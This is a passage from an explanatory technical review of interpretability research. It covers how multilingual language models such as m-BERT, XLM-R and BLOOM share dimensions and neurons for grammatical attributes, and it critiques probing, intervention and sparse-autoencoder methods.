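Languages share dimensions most clearly for grammatical number. For mood, none of the 105 language pairs had a significant overlap in m-BERT. Languages could still share dimensions for mood, because a pair can share ten, far more than expected by chance, and still fail the corrected significance test.

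Attributes with more values generally had less overlap, though number and person were exceptions. This may be partly because languages divide these attributes differently. Finnish has cases for being inside something and for moving out of it, which German expresses with prepositions. Even if m-BERT used the same dimensions for the nominative in both languages, the list for Finnish would have to include others for the cases German lacks.

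Languages of the same genus, a group of close relatives such as the Baltic languages, shared more dimensions than unrelated ones. Overlap also tended to rise with the similarity of two languages' syntax. However, this correlation was strongest for animacy, which in this sample is almost exclusive to Slavic languages, so it may reflect that group more than syntax.

Languages with more pretraining data had more overlap, and the correlation was very high. Stańczak and colleagues think that more data gives a language better representations, which are then more entangled with those of other languages. The overlap may also be higher because these languages tend to have larger treebanks, from which a search can identify the best dimensions more reliably. For example, if Russian and Portuguese used the same 50 dimensions for number, but each search found only half of them and filled the other 25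 places at random, the two lists would share only about 13 dimensions, or 27%.

Languages may therefore share many more dimensions than an average overlap of 20% indicates. To find out how much unreliable searches lower the overlap, one could split a treebank in two, run the search on each half, and compare the two lists of dimensions. Their overlap would be the highest one could expect between different languages. Choosing dimensions on the test data, as Stańczak and colleagues did, probably lowers the overlap further.

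### Is sharing a form of compression?

Stańczak and colleagues compared the three models by average overlap. XLM-R-base shared more dimensions between languages than m-BERT, which they attribute to its larger training set, and XLM-R-large shared fewer than XLM-R-base. They conjecture that sharing is a form of compression. A model too small to encode grammatical number separately for dozens of languages would have to learn one encoding that works for many of them, while a larger model could keep the encodings separate.

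The significance tests support the compression explanation less well. In the larger model, the proportion of significant pairs fell for most attributes but rose for number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all pairs. Over all attributes, it rose from 30% to 42%, whereas the compression explanation predicts a fall.

The two measures disagree partly because XLM-R-large has 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Random lists of 50 therefore share only 2.4 dimensions on average, so we would expect some fall in raw overlap. The significance threshold also falls (for number, from 12 shared dimensions to 10), so a pair sharing 10 would count as significant only in the larger model. Selecting the same proportion of dimensions from both models (67 from the larger one) would make the comparison fairer.

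The conjecture is plausible but has little support, because it rests on only two sizes of one model. The comparison with m-BERT doesn't help much, since XLM-R-base also has a different tokenizer and was trained on web text instead of Wikipedia.

### The overlap depends on the ranking

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* reports a smaller comparison that chose dimensions on validation data. It compared lists of the 30 best m-BERT dimensions, where two random lists would share 1.2 dimensions on average. For number, the overlap was significant among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic, so Russian and Portuguese do appear to share dimensions. The overlap was also significant for gender, and for case between Russian and Polish. The sharing is therefore not just a result of choosing dimensions on the test data.

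The overlap between languages depends much more on how the dimensions are ranked. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 dimensions in layer 7 of m-BERT, where two random lists would share about 13. Under Probeless, which ranks dimensions by the differences between class means, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 for grammatical number. Ranking by the linear probe's weights gave less overlap, and the Gaussian probe's greedy search gave almost none. Antverg and Belinkov think this inconsistency across languages may be a weakness of the Gaussian ranking.

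The rankings can differ this much even if m-BERT encodes number the same way in both languages. Suppose every informative dimension has a near-copy. Probeless selects both copies in each language, so its lists match, whereas greedy selection takes only one. If small differences in the data determine which copy it takes, the Spanish and French lists will share only half of their dimensions. With ten copies of each, they will share a tenth. Low overlap under greedy selection is therefore weak evidence that languages use different dimensions.

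A high overlap under Probeless can also mislead, because this ranking favours dimensions with large values, whatever the attribute or language. Antverg and Belinkov found that all the lists they compared in XLM-R overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, and usually more. They suggest that some dimensions encode several attributes.

Two lists can pass any test against random lists, including the permutation test, for reasons unrelated to the property being probed. Suppose that searches in all languages drew only on the same 200 of the 768 dimensions, but chose among those 200 at random. Two lists of 50 would then share 12.5 dimensions on average, enough to pass the corrected test for number, even though the lists had nothing to do with number in particular.

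A better baseline would be the overlap between different attributes. If Spanish and French number share 70 dimensions, but Spanish number and French tense share only 20, the shared dimensions are probably specific to number. If Spanish number and French tense share 65, the dimensions shared by Spanish and French number are not specific to number. In m-BERT, some lists overlapped less than expected by chance, so a general preference for certain dimensions is probably a smaller problem there than in XLM-R.

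These comparisons support the conclusion that dimensions useful for predicting number in one language are often useful for predicting it in another. They don't establish what proportion of its dimensions m-BERT reuses, since that figure ranges from near chance to 70% depending on the ranking.

### Neurons that affect verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) used causal mediation analysis instead of probes to measure how much each neuron affects a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb.

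Take the sentence "The doctor near the cars observes it". With the verb left blank, the model gives some probability to the wrong form, "observe", and some to the right one, "observes". Let $y$ be the first probability divided by the second. The experimenters then run the same sentence with "doctors" and record the value of one neuron. Finally, they go back to "doctor", set that neuron alone to the recorded value, and see how much $y$ changes:

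$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}}{y_{\text{before}}}\right]$$

This is the natural indirect effect, averaged over up to 200 sentences. If $y$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. A neuron with a large positive effect pushes the model towards the verb form that agrees with the subject.

Mueller and colleagues compared m-BERT with XGLM, a multilingual model with 564 million parameters. m-BERT is a masked model, which learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, while XGLM is autoregressive, so it predicts each word from those before it. The main comparison covered English, French, German and Dutch, which are related and have plenty of training data. If these languages didn't share agreement neurons, more distant ones probably wouldn't either.

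For each language and sentence structure, Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons from any layer that had the largest effects. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every structure. In m-BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase before the verb, such as the one about the doctor, and other sentences in which words separate the subject from the verb.

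An overlap can be statistically significant and still be very small. XGLM has 25,600 neurons, so two random lists of 30 share one or more only about 3.5% of the time, and a single shared neuron would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons in XGLM are specific to one language. They found much more overlap between different structures in one language than between languages. The overlap between languages was also no higher for the same structure than for different ones, so the few shared neurons weren't tied to one structure.

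These neurons seem to be involved in agreement. In English, they had almost no overlap with neurons that affect common word pairs such as "police officer" or plausible descriptions such as "red apple".

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the results for m-BERT seem to conflict with the probing study, where 40% of language pairs had significant overlap for number. A dimension can help a probe recognise a plural noun without affecting the verb that m-BERT predicts. Mueller and colleagues also selected 0.3% of the neurons across all layers, whereas Stańczak and colleagues selected 6.5% of one layer. A very short list is more likely to miss shared neurons that rank slightly lower in one of the two languages.

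The measure may also be less stable for m-BERT. When the model is almost certain of the right verb, $y$ is close to zero, so a small change in probability produces a very large relative change. For example, if $y$ rises from 0.001 to 0.3, the effect is 299. A few such sentences could determine which neurons make the top 30. For simple agreement, where the subject is next to the verb, changing a group of neurons together had an effect of up to about 340, but changing all the neurons had an effect near zero. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to many other neurons that weakly favour the wrong form.

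m-BERT does treat these languages similarly at a coarser level. The layers with the largest effects were much the same across languages in both multilingual models, but differed more between models trained on only one language each. m-BERT therefore seems to handle agreement in the same layers for different languages, though mostly with different neurons.

### Overlap during training

If compression produces sharing, overlap should grow as a model trains. Wang and colleagues tested this on saved versions of three autoregressive BLOOM models, using the 50 best dimensions for each of 13 languages. They expected overlap to rise steadily, but it did so only in the largest model. In the 560-million-parameter model, overlap fell almost to zero around step 600,000, at the end of training. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had a similar drop around step 400,000 but later recovered.

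Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through poor configurations during training, but they also mention that the saved files could be faulty. The faulty-file explanation deserves more weight for the 560-million-parameter model. Riemenschneider and Frank, who studied the same model a year later, excluded two of its saved versions because they appeared to be corrupted. The saved versions with low overlap also did worse in English, as one would expect from damaged files.

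The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, which fits the compression explanation. But the three models have 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance falls from 4.9% in the smallest to 2.4% in the largest. Comparing raw overlap therefore again favours the smallest model.

In the fully trained 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, overlap was highest for number and gender and peaked in the middle layers. It averaged 7% for case and 8% for mood, not far above chance, as in the 43-language study. Overlap dropped sharply in the last layer, although the last layers of m-BERT and XLM-R have substantial overlap. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives, since BLOOM's last layer has to predict the next word.

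They also tested whether overlap correlates with transfer between languages. They fine-tuned each saved version of the models on English, then tested it in other languages on tagging parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For individual language pairs, the correlation between overlap and transfer was between 0.53 and 0.72. This doesn't show that shared dimensions cause transfer, because a barely trained or damaged model will score low on both. For the largest model, which had no sudden drop, the correlation between average overlap and average transfer was 0.26 for parts of speech and 0.40 for the other task. Neither was statistically significant, but with four saved versions, only a very strong correlation could have been.

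Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for shared neurons that respond to meanings such as "earthquake" or "joy" instead of grammatical attributes. For each of 200 concepts in each language, they found the 500 feed-forward neurons in BLOOM that best distinguished sentences containing the concept from other sentences. Late in training, two languages had an average of about 83 of these 500 neurons in common in the 560-million-parameter version. Two lists drawn at random from the roughly 100,000 available neurons would share two or three. The sentences in other languages were machine translations of the same English ones, so the overlap may include neurons that respond to something incidental in those sentences, such as a name.

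A second experiment is less open to that objection. Riemenschneider and Frank fixed the neurons that detect a concept in Spanish text at their typical values for that concept, then let the model generate text freely. After 10,000 training steps, activating the "earthquake" neurons produced Spanish text about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, it produced mostly English text, still about earthquakes. By then, the neurons represented the concept independently of the language in which the researchers had found them.

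Riemenschneider and Frank take this change as evidence for compression. The change shows that representations of meaning converge during training, but it doesn't show that a shortage of capacity causes the convergence. They found the same trends in a version of BLOOM more than ten times larger, with 7.1 billion parameters, where a shortage of capacity should matter less.

More recent papers disagree about whether related languages share more neurons. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites work from the same year by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who found that the overlap of syntactic neurons correlates with the distance between languages. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites a study of models such as BLOOM, which found that similar languages did not necessarily share many neurons, and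 another which argues that language-specific neurons don't help transfer. Language-specific neurons respond to a whole language, such as French, so they could differ between two languages that encode grammatical number in the same dimensions.

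## Whether the model uses the selected dimensions

A dimension can help a probe predict tense without affecting anything m-BERT does, because the next layer may give that dimension almost no weight. Information is encoded if a probe can extract it, and the model uses it if changing it also changes the model's predictions in the expected way.

Elazar and colleagues drew this distinction in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses from every vector, and repeat until new linear probes fail. Then they measure how much the model's predictions change, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's performance on a property is not correlated with the property's importance to the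 task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a related 2021 result by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be highly accurate on properties the model doesn't need for its task.

Both studies concern whole representations. Antverg and Belinkov applied the same distinction to selected dimensions.

### Zeroing and shifting

They run a sentence through m-BERT up to layer 2, 7 or 12 and change the top-ranked dimensions in the vector of every word that has the attribute. The remaining layers process the altered vectors, and the model predicts a word at each position. Because no word is masked, m-BERT normally repeats the word it received, so any other prediction is an effect of the change.

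The simpler intervention sets the selected dimensions to zero. The other shifts them towards the mean of a different value. To turn a word with value $z$ into one with value $z'$, they replace each selected dimension $r_j$ with

$$r'_j = r_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the mean of dimension $j$ over training words with value $z$. If $\alpha_j$ is 1, the dimension moves by exactly the distance between the two means. Antverg and Belinkov use larger steps for higher-ranked dimensions. The coefficient is $\beta$ for the first dimension in the ranking and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the last. They tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 12 on development data and chose 8, because smaller values changed too few words and larger ones did too much unrelated damage.

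Antverg and Belinkov count the predictions that keep the lemma but change the value of the attribute, because a changed prediction alone does not show that the dimensions encode tense in particular. When they intervene on tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not. They call this measure CLWV, for "correct lemma, wrong value", and report it as a share of all predictions. They analyse the predicted words with the software library spaCy, which limited the experiment to English, Spanish and French.

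For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions of the Probeless ranking changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions had the right lemma with the other gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions changed only 1% of the predictions and produced no such gender changes. The 37% is a stronger result than it looks, because many Spanish nouns, such as "mesa" (table), have only one gender, which no intervention could change.

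Zeroing dimensions was ineffective almost everywhere. Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without increasing the error rate. Once they had zeroed 600 or 700, m-BERT mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

Redundancy would explain why. Suppose the later layers add up evidence about gender from 100 dimensions, each averaging 1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones. A typical feminine word has a total of 100. Zeroing half of the dimensions leaves 50, which is still clearly feminine. Shifting the same half by twice the distance between the means takes each of them from 1 to −3, and the total becomes 50 − 150 = −100, which is clearly masculine. So if zeroing the dimensions doesn't change the model's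 predictions, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores them.

The later layers clearly respond to these dimensions, in a way fairly specific to gender, but the experiment doesn't show how much they rely on them when the values are normal. The shift can move values far outside their normal range. With means of 1 and −1 and a coefficient of 8, for example, the top dimension of an average feminine word would move from 1 to −15. The experiment also tests only how the model reproduces a word it can see, which may draw on different information from choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

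### Three rankings under intervention

Antverg and Belinkov tested number and tense in all three languages and gender in Spanish and French. Across the three layers, this gives 24 combinations. They report CLWV at the saturation point, where shifting more dimensions hardly raises it. The table gives averages over the combinations, with the average number of shifted dimensions in brackets.

| Model | Probeless | Linear probe's weights | Gaussian probe's search |
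|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT | 25% (59) | 21% (93) | 16% (91) |
| XLM-R | 20% (51) | 20% (79) | 9% (90) |
| Models of one language | 36% (33) | 36% (51) | 32% (53) |

In m-BERT, Probeless had the highest CLWV in 19 of the 24 combinations and the linear ranking in the other five. The averages combine attributes with very different results. For English tense in the last layer, the linear ranking reached 51% and Probeless 46%, while for English number no ranking exceeded 17% in any layer.

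This nearly reverses the results from probing, where Probeless usually came last and the Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets. Antverg and Belinkov take this as further evidence that the Gaussian probe's success came from its classifier, which can memorise words, rather than from the dimensions it selects. But the classifier can't be the whole explanation. In their crossed experiment, the linear probe also did better with the Gaussian ranking when it used few dimensions, so those dimensions must be good for prediction.

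A better explanation may be that prediction and intervention need different sets of dimensions. Greedy selection skips near-copies of dimensions it has already chosen, whereas Probeless lists them all. Changing the model's output probably requires changing most of the copies, because the unchanged ones still indicate the old value. Redundancy would therefore make Probeless more useful for intervention, even though it makes it a poor ranking for a probe.

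The shifting formula also favours Probeless. It moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between the two means, which is what Probeless ranks by when an attribute has two values, so no other set of 50 dimensions would move further in total than Probeless's top 50. A dimension with equal means for both values wouldn't move at all, even if the model used it to interpret other dimensions. The same problem affects one of the controls. Shifting the bottom dimensions of a ranking never changed m-BERT's output, but for Probeless the formula barely moves these dimensions.

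A fairer test would replace the selected dimensions with their values from a real word of the other gender. This would treat all rankings alike and keep each dimension within its normal range, as the causal mediation study of verb agreement did for single neurons.

### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

Interventions test one model at a time. Another approach is to compare many models and see whether those with higher probe scores behave better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) did this for English syntax with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

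They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from its word vectors. The structural probe learns a linear map under which the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of steps between them in the tree. The orthogonal probe does the same with a rotation followed by a rescaling of each coordinate. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. A probe's score is the share of the tree's links it gets right.

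They measured behaviour with the 67,000 sentence pairs in BLiMP. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They then fitted a line predicting the models' BLiMP accuracy from their probe scores on the grammatical sentences.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
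| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between models that the fitted line explains, with a correction that can make it negative. None of the three relationships is significant. If a model's structural probe recovers ten more links per hundred, its expected BLiMP score is only 1.3 points higher.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena. The only significant result, found with two of the three probes, was for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to. They doubt this result because a control probe that recovered similarities between word meanings, with no training on syntax, significantly predicted performance on irregular verb forms.

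They also looked for the single link that should matter most in a sentence, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four difficult sets of pairs, most models had a mismatch about 40% to 60% of the time, where the link was found but the model failed the pair, or the link was missed but the model passed. Two unrelated results that are each right half the time would disagree 50% of the time. Finally, they compared each model's probe scores on sentences from pairs it passed and pairs it failed. At least five models had significantly higher scores on the pairs they passed in only 8 of the 67 sets.

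The comparison between models is weaker evidence than the results for individual links and sentences, because it has only 32 data points, whereas each model contributes thousands of sentences. With 32 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to be significant, and the figures for the structural probe correspond to about 0.28. The data are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one.

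A lack of correlation between models also doesn't show that they don't use the trees their vectors encode. All 32 models might use the trees equally well and differ in something else, such as how well they handle rare words. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, reasoning that there was no correlation to explain. But interventions would still have been worthwhile, because a model can use information in ways that comparing models doesn't reveal.

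The study bears only indirectly on intrinsic probing, because it tested whole vectors and sentence trees instead of selected dimensions and attributes such as tense. It gives no reason to think that the dimensions a search selects are unused. But even probes with access to the whole vector failed to predict how well a model handles syntax in its output, so it is unsafe to infer from a high NMI on 50 dimensions that a model handles an attribute well in its output.

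### The choice of axes

Every method so far selects coordinates, which depend on the axes used to describe the vector. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the information they hold.

For example, take two dimensions with a variance of 1 and no correlation within each tense. The means for past and present verbs are two units apart along the diagonal, so each dimension averages about 0.71 for past verbs and −0.71 for present ones. If the tenses are equally common, the best possible probe has these accuracies before and after rotating the axes by 45 degrees:

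| Axes | First dimension (%) | Second dimension (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 76 | 84 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 84 | 50 | 84 |

With the original axes, a search would find that the model encodes tense in two dimensions, but after the rotation it would find one informative dimension and one useless one. Both results are correct. They differ only because the axes changed, since the rotation doesn't affect how much information about tense the vectors contain.

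With 768 dimensions, the effect is much larger. Suppose the means are six units apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe on the whole vector is then right 99.9% of the time, however the axes lie. The accuracy of smaller sets depends on the direction of the line between the two means:

| Direction of the difference | Best dimension (%) | Best 50 (%) | Random 50 (%) |
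|---|---|---|---|
| Along one axis | 99.9 | 99.9 | 53 |
| In a random direction | 64 | 96 | 78 |
| Equally along all axes | 54 | 78 | 78 |

In the middle row, the direction is random, so the axes have no special meaning. Using the best 50 dimensions still gives the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 78% for a random 50, because some axes are always closer to the relevant direction than others. A selected set that clearly beats random sets is therefore not evidence that m-BERT organises grammar along its axes. The rotation control described earlier would test whether it does.

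### Do transformers have preferred axes?

The strongest argument against preferred axes comes from the architecture. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the vectors passed between layers are called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes an exact symmetry in transformers that use RMSNorm, a common operation that rescales a vector according to its length. If one rotates every vector in the residual stream and makes matching changes to all the matrices that read from it or write to it, the model computes exactly the same function, so one can't tell from its behaviour which axes it uses.

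The symmetry doesn't hold exactly for m-BERT. Its older form of normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned factor and sends the result directly into the residual stream, so we can't simply fold those factors into neighbouring matrices to preserve the symmetry. This makes the axes somewhat special, but it doesn't imply that any of them encodes tense.

Even where the symmetry is exact, training might produce some of the equivalent models more often than others. Most language models learn with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its path depends on the axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. In a small experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the axes changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size, but changed the result of gradient descent only by rounding error. The original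 axes weren't better on average, though, because the initial weights had no preferred direction.

The axes affect performance in a real language model. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a small GPT-2 after rotating its entire 125-million-parameter space, and Adam did significantly worse. This rotation mixes weights from different layers, so it is much more drastic than rotating the residual stream.

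*From Attention to Activation* (2024) finds that Adam and similar algorithms produce extreme values in a few coordinates of a model's vectors. A version of Adam that does its calculations along rotated axes almost eliminates these outliers. Some coordinates of trained models are therefore special, but the outliers may have nothing to do with grammar, and they can distort the Gaussian and Probeless rankings.

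The case for preferred axes is much better inside the feed-forward layers, because of their nonlinear function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Unlike a probe's score, this shows that the model uses the neurons, although they are not coordinates of the residual stream.

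### Single neurons and superposition

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to $k$ feed-forward neurons, and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. They tested over 100 properties, including verb tense and programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

A single neuron was nearly enough to identify some properties. For example, one neuron was active almost only on French text. To check whether the model used it, researchers fixed it at zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest, which has about 524,000, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Larger models may use more neurons for the same function, which would fit the failure of zeroing in m-BERT.

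Other neurons respond to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect pairs of words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons seemed nearly perfect on the probing data, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many different unrelated phrases. Three neurons all responded to "social security" but otherwise to different phrases, and the sum of their values could identify it almost perfectly.

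This is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Superposition makes selecting individual neurons a questionable goal, since the best three for "social security" also encode many other properties. But if a probe needs several neurons, that doesn't prove superposition. A probe for "athlete" might need several because the model has a separate neuron for each sport.

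Larger models generally needed fewer neurons per property. However, the number needed for parts of speech hardly changed with model size, and some properties split into more specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for capital letters, while a large model might have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code.

### Selecting among learned features

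If neither coordinates nor neurons are the right units, one can try to learn better ones from the vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates a vector $r$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$r \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, and the number $z_i$, called a latent, is that direction's strength in this vector. Training favors accurate reconstructions in which most latents are zero. The directions don't have to align with the axes, and there can be many more of them than dimensions, so an SAE can in principle separate properties in superposition. Dimension selection then becomes a search for the latents that best predict an attribute.

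Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether this improves probing on 113 two-way classification tasks, including grammaticality, logical entailment and whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's vector for the last token and selected the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference between class means, which for two classes is the same criterion as Probeless. They trained a linear probe on these latents and compared it with five kinds of probe on the original vector.

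The main test simulates a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data. When SAE probes are added to the options, the researcher picks an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score falls slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve results when training data was scarce, one class was rare, or some training labels were wrong.

They often did worse than an ordinary linear probe when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences (guessing gives 0.5). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

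An earlier positive result may have depended on a weak comparison. Letting SAE probes combine information from all the tokens in a text, instead of using only the last, raised the share of tasks on which they beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the choice of baseline matters but warns against attributing all the disagreement between studies to it, since they also differ in which latents they select and how they train their classifiers.

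Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, and they suggest testing cases where those features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) runs this test on artificial vectors built from known features. Linear probes detected features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. So a mismatch between human labels and the model's own categories doesn't fully explain the SAE's disadvantage.

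Linear probes can fail on new combinations of features when the features are in superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with three features squeezed into two dimensions. In training, the first feature appears only together with the second, so a linear probe learns to ignore the second feature's direction. In the test, the first feature appears with the third, which pushes the vector in a direction the probe has not learned to ignore, so it makes mistakes. The paper reports that SAEs also fail on new combinations. Sparse coding, which works out the few active features separately for each vector instead of using a fixed encoder, succeeds in the example.

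These comparisons mostly test whether SAEs improve prediction, where a probe on the original vector has a large advantage because it can use all 3,584 of Gemma's dimensions. Intrinsic probing would instead need to compare the best 16 latents with the best 16 coordinates or neurons. If tense lay along a diagonal direction, one latent could replace hundreds of coordinates, even if a probe on the whole vector remained slightly more accurate. The evidence is mixed. Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so an SAE may add little there.

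A high score from a few latents wouldn't show that they are the model's own features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder kept its random initial weights throughout training. With the five best latents for each task, these versions scored only 3% to 8% lower.
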